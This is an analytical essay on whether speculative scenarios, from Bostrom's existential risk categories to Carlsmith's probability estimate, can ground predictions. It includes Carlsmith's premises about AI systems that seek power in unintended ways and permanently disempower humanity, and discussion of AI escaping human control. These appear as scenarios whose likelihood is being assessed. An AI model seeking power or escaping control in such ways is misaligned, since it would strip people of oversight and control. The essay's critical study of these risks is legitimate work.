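# Can speculative scenarios about transhumanist futures ground sound predictions? The critique of scenario-based existential risk analysis

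## What is the objection to existential risk scenarios?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who study such risks look at familiar dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. They also look at dangers from technologies that did not exist when they wrote about them, including machines far more intelligent than any person, bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves, and human minds transferred to computers. There is no record of past disasters involving such technologies, so writing about them often relies on scenarios. A scenario describes a sequence of events that leads to a possible future, with or without a probability attached. A forecast must state what will happen, with a probability and a date, so that somebody can score it later.

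Critics object that writers on existential risk treat scenarios as forecasts, and that the scenarios leave out the things most likely to stop them from coming true. This matters in practice because governments listen to these writers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety collected signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026, *AI going rogue?*).

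### Bostrom's definition and the posthuman future

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) set out the field's basic vocabulary in *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probable they are, and reserved the word "existential" for those that are global in scope and terminal in intensity. Such risks could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

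The word "potential" ties existential risk to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond current human biological and mental limits. Bostrom's four categories of disaster show the connection. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater capacities and much longer lives. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is a posthuman civilisation that slowly loses whatever we value. Only the bang can be defined without reference to a posthuman future. Among the crunches Bostrom listed "technological arrest", in which the move to a posthuman world proves too difficult. By his definition, this would be an existential disaster even if people lived on in peace and comfort.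 He accepted this consequence, writing that without technology the chances of avoiding existential risks would be nil.

In a 2013 article, Bostrom replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, and counted a failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe. Critics sometimes attribute the later phrase to the 2002 paper, which does not use it. This makes little difference, since a stable civilisation that never reaches the specified stage counts as a catastrophe under both definitions.

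Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked in existential risk research, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) calls the framework they found in the field's most widely read publications the "techno-utopian approach". They say it rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, no matter who enjoys it or when) and strong longtermism (the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very distant future). Together, these views lead to the argument that a technologically mature future could hold enormous value, that losing it would be a catastrophe, and that people today therefore have an overwhelming duty to prevent the loss, by exceptional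 measures if necessary. The argument involves very large numbers, such as Bostrom's estimate, cited by Cremer and Kemp, that our descendants could run about 10^38 simulated conscious beings per century in Earth's supercluster of galaxies alone.

Cremer and Kemp point out that this scheme puts near-term extinction by nuclear war in the same category as a billion years of sustainable, fair human life without major technical progress. They doubt that many people would agree with this grouping. They note that 90% of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association were men, and that the median age was in the early thirties. They also say that an unpopular view may still be correct, and that the techno-utopian approach is an "ideal type" that individual authors fit to varying degrees.

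This affects prediction less than the critics sometimes suggest. Bostrom thought a crunch much less probable than a bang and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking, so the most contestable part of his definition has little effect on his own assessment of the danger. A person with no wish to become posthuman also has good reason to fear extinction. But the hoped-for future and the feared one depend on largely the same technologies. Of the eleven kinds of bang on Bostrom's list, at least four require machines that nobody had built in 2002: two require self-replicating nanorobots, one superintelligence, and one computers powerful enough to simulate whole civilisations. He ranked the list roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, above nuclear war. Someone who already expects such machines to transform human life for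 the better may find it easy to assume that they will be built soon enough to cause extinction.

### Four uses of a scenario

Whether a scenario fails depends on its author's purpose. Writers use scenarios to predict, to show that something is possible, to explore options and to persuade, and Bostrom did all four in a single paper.

Nick Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to set the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no date. Without one, the forecast is incomplete and nobody can score it. In a footnote, he remarked that betting on human extinction would be foolish because a winner could never collect.

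Bostrom's entry on physics disasters is meant only to show that such a disaster is possible, in the sense that people cannot yet be sure it won't happen. Some had speculated that particle accelerator experiments might tip the vacuum of space into a lower energy state and destroy everything in an expanding bubble. Bostrom said that this seemed impossible on the best current theories, but he kept it on the list because physicists run experiments when they do not know what will happen. He also counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk at the time, because some of the scientists who built the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and those present could not be sure that it wouldn't. We now know that it could not have done so.

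To explore options, Bostrom asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can construct a wide range of objects to atomic precision. In this scenario, dangerous replicators are much easier to make than defences against them, and other laboratories are close behind. He concluded that governments might have to use force against a country that refused regulation. Readers can learn something from the exercise without believing that an assembler is coming, but the exercise alone would not justify bombing a laboratory.

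Bostrom's last aim was to persuade people that existential risks needed more public awareness and more research. He complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about these risks.

The problem arises when readers treat a hypothetical scenario as a forecast. The assembler story opens with "suppose", and a few lines later Bostrom says that one can "confidently predict" that the technology will soon reach rogue nations and hate groups. His prediction depends on the opening supposition, and a reader who forgets this will take it for an unconditional forecast, which Bostrom did not make.

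*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes separating the writing of scenarios from the estimation of their likelihood. One group writes detailed narratives of catastrophe, and insurance underwriters then assign probabilities and costs to them. The paper uses a mathematical model to argue for keeping the two groups independent. That seems sensible, because someone who has spent months making a disaster vivid is probably a poor judge of its likelihood.

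Confusion between the uses can also do harm. In the book chapter version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp warn of "response risk", the chance that the field will recommend measures that leave humanity worse off. Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, gives an example in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). Grba cites a 2019 paper in which Bostrom described universal surveillance as a protection against technologies that might prove ruinous. Every citizen would wear a device full of cameras and microphones. Grba reads this as a policy proposal and fears that authoritarian governments could do the same.

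### Three claims inside one charge

Grba also states the general objection more fully than anyone else. He finds the field's speculations "often insufficiently conclusive for making sound predictions and recommendations". He makes three complaints without distinguishing them: that the technologies are imaginary, that they have no precedent, and that the scenarios leave out computational, physical and material limits. These complaints need to be considered separately because answering each would require different evidence.

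One objection is that the technologies are imaginary. Grba's main example is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which in his reading explains how an already superintelligent program might take over the world but never how such a program would come to exist. Cremer and Kemp make a related point about value. Calculations that favour the far future over people alive today often assume continued technological development, happy descendants and settlements among the stars. These are fair criticisms of a missing step. It is a much weaker criticism that a technology does not exist yet, since that was once true of every technology. Some items on Bostrom's list were also less imaginary than others. By the time he wrote about engineered viruses, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every infected animal and half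 of the vaccinated ones. No laboratory had made anything comparable to self-replicating nanorobots. The objection also goes out of date, particularly for AI, where a verdict from 2021 or even 2025 has to be checked against the systems that exist now.

Grba argues that the arrival of a generally intelligent machine would be a unique event, so forecasters have no past cases for checking whether the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Bostrom had conceded in 2002 that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent, though small meteor impacts help us estimate the odds of a large one. Grba concludes that the scenarios should carry no weight in policy. Bostrom drew the opposite lesson, arguing that humanity cannot learn about extinction by trial and error, or wait for a demonstration of the danger that might itself end humanity. Neither conclusion quite follows,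 because without past cases it is hard to defend a confident estimate of either 25% or nearly zero.

The complaint about limits is the most promising of the three, because anyone can test it with physics and arithmetic, but it is also the one that the critics support least. Grba backs it with a single endnote to a book by the biologist Stuart Kauffman and offers no calculation. Two humanities scholars, Schuster and Woods (2021), give it one sentence in *Calamity Theory*, claiming that scientists have identified limits of complexity that computation can never cross. Their main objection to Bostrom concerns technological maturity, which they read as a plan to leave behind the mortal, vulnerable condition that gives human life its meaning, so that merely staying human becomes a kind of failure. Their one remark that bears directly on scenarios is that writers on existential risk have never properly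 worked out the difference between the unlikely and the impossible. Bostrom's accelerator disasters, which he calls seemingly impossible but lists anyway, illustrate this. Milton Mueller, a scholar of technology policy, makes the related argument that intelligence does not by itself give a machine power over the physical world.

"Limits" can mean two things here. A hard limit is a bound imposed by the laws of physics or mathematics, so a scenario that breaks one is impossible. A bottleneck is a scarce input, such as chips, electricity or time for experiments, that slows a process until somebody supplies more, so it may only make a scenario arrive later and become more expensive. Grba's phrase about principal limits of computation and material constraints covers both, and the critics seldom say which they mean.

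### A review of the published papers

Part of the complaint about limits concerns what people have and have not written, which readers can check without knowing any physics. Bareis and colleagues did so in a review for the journal *AI and Ethics*. (Some web pages wrongly credit the review to Mueller.) On 27 September 2024 they searched two databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 records and had 188 left after removing duplicates, 110 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three authors read each of these 81 peer-reviewed papers, using a common coding sheet.

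They examine how the papers define AI and connect it with existential risk, how the papers handle time, probability and plausibility, and which material, institutional, economic and social conditions the papers discuss when describing how an AI comes to escape human control.

The reviewers found that many papers define AI by comparing it with human abilities, and that a considerable proportion bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often assuming that machines will acquire them. Calculated probabilities and dates were very common. Several papers relied on an expert survey that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and one philosopher argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. The reviewers write that "almost no contribution" discussed the conditions that AI depends on, and that most papers treated AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities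 keep growing. Among the few exceptions they name, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote about resource constraints and the difficulty of making ever smaller transistors, and Leggett compared runaway AI with the economic system that the large technology companies already drive.

This is the best available evidence that the scenarios in academic journals leave out material conditions, but it has weaknesses. Bareis and colleagues report their results in phrases such as "a considerable proportion" and "almost no contribution", and never say how many of the 81 papers mentioned chips, electricity or regulation. The sample also includes papers that had no particular reason to discuss power stations, such as an essay that applies a Catholic theologian's ideas to evil machines and an article on what people would owe to AI systems that could suffer. At least one text, as the reviewers describe it,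 comes closer to taking a different position on material conditions, which may be wrong, than to ignoring them. They say that this text, by Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that advanced AI depends mainly on a new idea and much less on hardware.

The reviewers also draw a larger conclusion than their method supports. They end by calling these futures speculative "wishful worries", in contrast to plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritise. A paper that ignores the supply of chips has a gap in its argument, but reading more papers of the same kind will not show whether the supply of chips would in fact prevent the outcome. The conditions whose omission the reviewers most regret include disputes between states over chips, financial bubbles, inflation and the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands. These are bottlenecks and political circumstances, not laws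 of nature, so the review lends little support to the stronger claim, in Grba and in Schuster and Woods, that computation itself has limits which rule the scenarios out.

Bareis and colleagues also searched narrowly. To enter the sample, a paper had to use terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI" and make existential risk its main subject, so a study of how much electricity or how many chips AI will need over the next ten years could easily be excluded. The search left out everything published after September 2024, as well as working papers and technical reports, where researchers publish much of their modelling of computing power and energy. They admit that the two databases they used do not cover every publication or, apparently, every scientific view. They also cite an earlier review which found that writing outside peer-reviewed journals dominates the debate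 about AI and existential risk, so by their own account they sampled the smaller part of it.

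## Can "if this technology existed" support a prediction?

Bostrom's assembler story moves quickly from "suppose" to a confident prediction. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, found the same move in the literature on the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Ethicists were debating thought-reading devices, new senses and unlimited lifespans, none of which anyone could produce. Nordmann criticised both supporters and opponents for making these prospects more credible by arguing about them as if they were on their way.

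### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann objects to a three-step argument that he calls "foreshortening of the conditional". A writer suggests that some technology might become possible, describes a consequence as though readers had already accepted that it will exist, and then demands attention or action now.

In one example, Nordmann accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder, even though there is not yet a treatment to withhold. Nordmann does not attribute this version to anybody, and it is cruder than most of the writing he criticises. The closest he comes to naming a source is a footnote quoting Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who sees no difference between preventing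 a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

He contrasts this with how people responded to global warming. When they heard that the Netherlands would be under water if current trends continued, they asked whether the trends would continue and what could stop them. Nobody called for an ethics of life in a submerged country. They examined the "if" by looking at present conditions, the step that foreshortening leaves out.

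The draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces contain a real example. Paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could spell out words on a screen by concentrating. They managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring the devices to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that controlling a device by concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. The extrapolation is also doubtful because two measurements fit many different curves. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, patients would have managed about 22 letters a minute in 2020, whereas if it had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, they would have overtaken ordinary speech before 2014. The forecast could still have come true, but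 readers could not tell which trend it assumed.

Nordmann also argues that ethical attention is scarce. Ethicists who spend time on thought-controlled machines have less for deep-brain stimulation, which already relieves tremors and severe depression and can alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. This may be a good reason to work on something else, but it isn't evidence about whether the speculative technology will arrive.

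Nordmann's distinction between physical and technical possibility bears on prediction. A technology is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, but technically possible only if people can build it, so showing that a scenario breaks no physical law does not show that people could build what it describes. Nordmann thinks that many promises about nanotechnology treat the two as the same. In *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones quotes Nordmann's complaint that as a citizen he is "overtaxed" if he must prepare for humans soon engineering everything that a few laws of nature permit.

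Nordmann is less careful about his own estimates. He quotes a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as a leap from "we cannot rule it out" to "it is as likely as not", compares it with the way creationists shift the burden of proof, and calls the prospect incredible. Bostrom claimed less than that in the quoted passage. Nordmann gave no more argument for his verdict on machine intelligence than the enthusiasts gave for theirs, and it looks less plausible now than when he wrote it.

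He also thinks nobody needs a method for telling good scenarios from bad ones, because we can recognise reasonable extrapolations in other ways, for example by checking whether currently funded research relies on them. Funding is a weak test, because funders can believe hype too.

### Roache's defence of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. *Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, sets out her case in detail before criticising it. Her main argument is that some future possibilities would do great harm or great good, and people should work out which are which so they can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones. This takes ethical judgement, so ethicists ought to think about possibilities that may never arise. Otherwise science would develop without moral guidance, and ethicists could only deal with problems that had already appeared or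 were about to.

Roache points out that ordinary decisions also involve weighing future events, many of which never happen. She adds that some important projects began when people speculated about solutions to a moral problem. Her examples are embryo selection as a response to genetic disorders and carbon capture as a response to global warming.

She denies that a low probability settles the matter. If a child is trapped in a cave, we expect a search party to go in even if it probably won't find the child alive, because the child's life is worth so much. She also mentions a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, on the grounds that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

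Roache also doubts that people can know in advance which work will benefit society, since fads, prejudice and misconceptions affect their judgement. If they had followed a rule of dealing with current problems first, they might have ignored antibiotic resistance, because drugs could still treat the relevant diseases. She accepts that some possibilities are too unlikely to deserve anyone's time. But she considers the dispute about speculation a distraction, and thinks people should ask what they value most and how to get more of it.

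King and colleagues criticize each of these examples. The lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs were worried. If any chance of catastrophe above zero justified a ban, governments would have to prohibit all chemical synthesis, because some new compound might destroy the ozone layer. When there are several children in several caves and too few rescuers, it is reasonable to start where the chances are best. Antibiotic resistance was already a problem, since patients with resistant *Staphylococcus* infections were more likely to die than similar patients whose infections responded to the usual drugs. King and colleagues also object that Roache's main argument, taken literally, would oblige ethicists to evaluate every imaginable future. They still end up fairly close to her, because they accept that speculative possibilities have a legitimate place in moral thinking, provided that people weigh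 them against current and imminent problems by their stakes and likelihood.

Roache is right that nobody can set aside the incredible futures without first deciding which ones are incredible, and that this takes some speculation. Her point does not depend on her examples, and Nordmann himself had speculated in this way before he dismissed such futures. The task is also less daunting than King and colleagues suggest, because a first look can be brief and most futures will not need a second.

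But Roache's reply gives no reason to think any speculative technology is more likely. The rescuers in her example go in because the child might be alive, even if they don't believe that the child is. She defends preparing for an outcome, which is different from predicting it. Expected-value arguments for acting on small probabilities also need probability estimates, which she doesn't provide in her reply.

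### Exploring without predicting

The editors of a book on nanoethics had argued that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than meeting a disruptive technology unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answer that this overlooks the other questions ethicists could have worked on. By then nanoethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought most of this work was too futuristic. Remote monitoring of patients, for instance, had received little attention, although it was likely to change relations between patients, doctors and hospitals.

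Nordmann and Rip are more useful on how to examine an "if". Scenarios about reading thoughts from brain activity start from real and rapid advances in sensors and imaging, but they assume that linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology will advance as quickly, when progress in those fields tends to be much slower. The brain also adapts to an implant, so engineers cannot predict how the device will perform without understanding the brain and the implant as one system. Nordmann and Rip want a public discussion about the "quality of promises", because people who make claims on behalf of nanotechnology rarely have to account for them. They accept that ethics has always used hypothetical cases and ask only for less speculation.

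Eminent scientists make such promises too. King and colleagues cite Francis Collins, who directed the US National Human Genome Research Institute. In a 1999 lecture, Collins imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 taking a battery of genetic tests and receiving preventive drugs matched to the results. The obstacles he warned of were ethical and practical, but researchers later found that the genetic markers they had linked to common diseases were poor predictors of an individual's health.

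Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies on two conditions. Those who speculate must be clear about what kind of knowledge supports their claims, and nobody may classify the result as applied ethics, the branch of ethics that deals with practical problems. Grunwald prefers to call it explorative philosophy. A story about people who never forget anything could help us work out what forgetting is good for, even if such people never exist. Speculation about idealised technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations, as Maslen (2015) argued in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School.

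Later writers have refined this position. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, distinguishes four approaches to the future: predicting it, planning strategically, exploring alternatives, and critically examining the futures that people imagine. Urueña thinks Nordmann's criticisms apply to a narrow idea of anticipation, in which people use knowledge of what may come to prepare for it, and that they strengthen the case for critical examination. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, apply the lessons of nanoethics to quantum technology, which they think is roughly where nanotechnology was in the 2000s.

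*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) proposes that the choice of approach may also depend on how mature a technology is. Ethicists would first study the visions and promises people attach to the technology, then assess its consequences once its effects become clearer. This timetable does not suit existential risk very well, because people may no longer be able to change course by the time the effects are clear. De Jong acknowledges the problem and allows that even improbable scenarios may deserve serious consideration when the impact could be vast.

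Grunwald's position protects speculation, but it also implies that a speculative scenario cannot support advice, which people who write about existential risk usually want to give. Anyone who wants to draw advice from such a scenario needs a reason to believe that the technology it assumes will exist.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) offers one such reason, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He reasons that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort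 will succeed. Funding decisions would then affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it eventually does.

This comes close to the assumption that Nordmann accused nanotechnologists of never examining. Bostrom does examine it and names two ways it could be false. A technology might be too difficult for people ever to develop, or they might be able to develop it but never do so.

The conjecture therefore assumes that nothing important is permanently too hard or too expensive, that somebody will eventually want to make the small remaining effort, and that nobody will stop them. A permanent and effective ban on some capability would be a counterexample. The Effective Altruism Forum's short reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, leaves out the words "important basic" and extends the claim to all capabilities that physics allows, which makes it much harder to believe.

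Bostrom makes no assumption about the order in which technologies arrive, though he writes that the results may depend on it and that having a capability does not imply using it. The order matters greatly for existential risk, as in his assembler story, where replicators were likely to come before defences. The conjecture also has no date, so nobody can ever check it in a given year and declare it false. Bostrom argues elsewhere in the paper that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future, just as a traveller's position after one hour may be hard to guess although she will certainly have arrived after five. This may be true of the eventual outcome, but a catastrophe would happen before that outcome is reached.

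The conjecture applies only if development continues. If one of the extinctions on Bostrom's 2002 list happened, research would stop, and the conjecture would no longer apply to technologies that had not yet arrived. It therefore cannot show that every dangerous machine on the list will be built.

To find out what is possible, Bostrom recommends what the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science", which uses computer simulations and established physical laws to study systems that nobody can build yet. Bostrom admits that this will not always give a definite answer. When it does, we learn whether physics permits a machine, but not what it would cost, who would want it or when it might come.

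### Fiction and the choice of precedents

Without a working machine to study, people often rely on stories. According to Grba, science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid foresight, because it is drama made for popular consumption. A story's invented technology has to be imaginable within the story's world but need not be possible in ours. Bostrom makes a similar distinction. He has no objection to futures written for their symbolism or entertainment value, but he considers only those whose authors want them judged by literal plausibility.

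Novelists and screenwriters choose events that make a good plot, so they leave out the many cases in which a new machine works tolerably well and nobody gets hurt. However many films show robots rebelling, none of them records a real case. Fiction can also seem more prophetic than it is. Grba notes that fiction has inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, so a device may resemble something in a novel because its inventor got the idea there.

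Scenarios can similarly make each other seem more credible. Nordmann quotes a 2006 *Guardian* article about a prediction that people would routinely use brain implants and memory enhancements within 30 years. The journalist assured readers that this was not far-fetched because it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. The journalist consulted no cognitive scientists or medical researchers about the prediction, and supported it only by noting that other people had made wilder ones.

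Real precedents are better evidence, but forecasters have to choose which ones to use. They normally take a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and ask how often the event occurred among them. When the event has no precedent, the choice of class can determine the answer. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan has argued that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport systems were all attempts to transcend human nature. If he is right, radical human enhancement would come next in a long series of successes. Nordmann replies that these technologies made the world more manageable for people with limited bodies and minds, without changing those limits. On his view, none of them is a precedent for radical enhancement. The two disagree about how to classify these technologies, and more facts about the technologies won't settle that.

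A rough calculation shows how much a prediction can depend on the choice of starting date. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened by treating every past year as an equal opportunity for it. After *n* years without the event, the chance of seeing it in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Consider superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field. If we count from 1956, when researchers founded AI as a field, there have been 70 years without a superintelligence, and the rule gives a 12% chance of one in the next ten. If we count from the beginnings of agriculture, about 10,000 years ago, the chance is 0.1%.

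The later starting date is more sensible, since nobody in the Bronze Age was trying to build such a machine. But the same reasoning suggests narrowing the class again, to periods of unusually fast progress in AI when many experts expected more, and there have been too few of those to calculate a rate. Both figures also leave out what people know about how present systems work. Neither is a good forecast, but a writer could quote either as the historical base rate.

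### What follows from an "if"

Some conclusions follow from a conditional without a forecast of whether the technology will arrive. If it is true that a technology would cause a disaster, and the technology arrives, the disaster follows. If the disaster cannot happen, either the technology will never arrive or the claim about its effects is false. Conditionals also support contingency plans. A government can decide today how it would respond if a laboratory announced a molecular assembler, and it will have lost little if that never happens.

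A prediction also needs a probability for the "if". The chance that a technology arrives and causes a disaster is the chance that it arrives, multiplied by the chance that it causes the disaster once it is here. A detailed scenario usually supports only the second of these probabilities. Suppose an author argues convincingly that a machine would be 90% likely to cause a disaster if it existed. If the machine has a 5% chance of arriving this century, the chance that both happen is 4.5%.

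A demand for immediate action can be justified even if the technology is unlikely, as Roache saw, but it needs more support than a conditional claim about what would happen if the technology existed. It requires some estimate of the technology's likelihood, a reason to think that waiting would be too late, and a comparison with what the same money and attention could achieve elsewhere. The mere possibility of the technology provides none of these. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic*, finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics than in foundational moral philosophy. Claims about when a technology will arrive, who will build it and whether defences will be ready also need evidence from outside the scenario, because within it they are assumptions.

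## How far can the probabilities given to such scenarios be trusted?

People who estimate the probability of a speculative scenario usually divide it into steps and estimate each one. They then combine the estimates using the conjunction rule, under which the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, or P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Since no probability is greater than 1, adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, and almost always makes it less probable.

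Adding details to a scenario makes it less probable, but readers often find it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although every future that fits its description also fits the first group's. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combined story seem more likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. It also makes scenarios about superintelligence more convincing. Readers find a takeover easier to picture when a writer explains how the machine earns its first money and which laboratory it hires,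 even though those details make the scenario less probable.

### Steps that multiply and routes that add

Suppose a scenario needs six steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If each step is 95% likely, the chance is about 74%. Adding 15 points to each step nearly triples the result, and it would be hard to settle which estimate is right with evidence about a machine that nobody has built.

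Alternative routes to the same outcome raise its total probability. If there are *n* independent routes, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Four independent routes at 26% each give about 70%. But if all four share their first five steps and differ only in the last, the total is just 33%, because a failure in any shared step blocks them all. Many stories of AI catastrophe overlap like this, since in all of them somebody builds the machine and then loses control of it.

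Both calculations are easy to abuse. A sceptic can list many necessary steps and give each a moderate probability, and the product will be tiny. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that an alarmed writer can do the reverse, listing many possible routes to an outcome to make the total probability large. Ten independent routes at 3% each give 26%, but at 10% each, which may not sound much bolder, they give 65%.

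### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 for his estimate so that he and many of his readers could expect to see whether he was right.

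| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
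| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

He did not claim much precision. When he gave the premises low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly with his mood. He also had two doubts about the whole exercise. His picture of the future seemed to him very specific, and he suspected that such visions are generally wrong. The people he talked to most about the subject were also selected for worrying about it.

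Raising the probabilities of the first five premises by only 6 to 12 percentage points each would double his figure from 5% to 10%. His probability for the first premise is also out of date. Someone who now thinks, given AI's progress since 2021, that such systems will almost certainly be possible by 2070 would get about 8% without changing anything else.

Open Philanthropy asked others to review the draft, and Carlsmith published their comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Twelve reviewers gave an overall probability. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was above 77%, almost four million times as high, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On the third premise, about the difficulty of building safe systems, Thorstad gave 0.1% and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 75%. The list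 of premises helped the reviewers see where they disagreed, but it did not bring them closer to agreement.

### Can too many steps make the answer too low?

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he thinks that estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages tend to be too low. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

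Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. People estimate the probability of a later stage without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If Trump has won four stages, for example, he is probably a stronger candidate than people thought, so his estimated chances of winning the fifth should rise. People also treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so a long enough list of stages will make almost any outcome look improbable.

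Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise does not refute a 2% forecast. The 74% is better evidence against Silver's method, since it shows how much the early successes should have changed his view of the later stages. But Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that nobody reason this way. According to a comment under his post, the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme on prediction, broke questions into stages all the time.

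Soares points out in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step of an argument near 50%. Six such steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. He suspects that Carlsmith's 5% owes more to this effect than to the evidence. He also shows that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, if the technical problem is fairly easy, and if researchers are competent and careful. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares does not endorse those numbers, but they show how much the result depends on which outcome is assumed to require every condition to hold.

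Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require many things to happen, and that multiplying probabilities is reasonable for those claims. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the skill was in choosing steps that match the real structure of the problem and making any common cause a separate premise, such as, in Silver's case, that Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, because two might be enough.

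Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5%. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because he had chosen the numbers to be consistent with his longer version. A better test would give the long list to one group and the short list to another. Soares came closer to this by making quick guesses for both versions himself, and got 69% from six premises and 77% from three. Using fewer premises raised his estimate, but by much less than the gap between his estimates and Carlsmith's.

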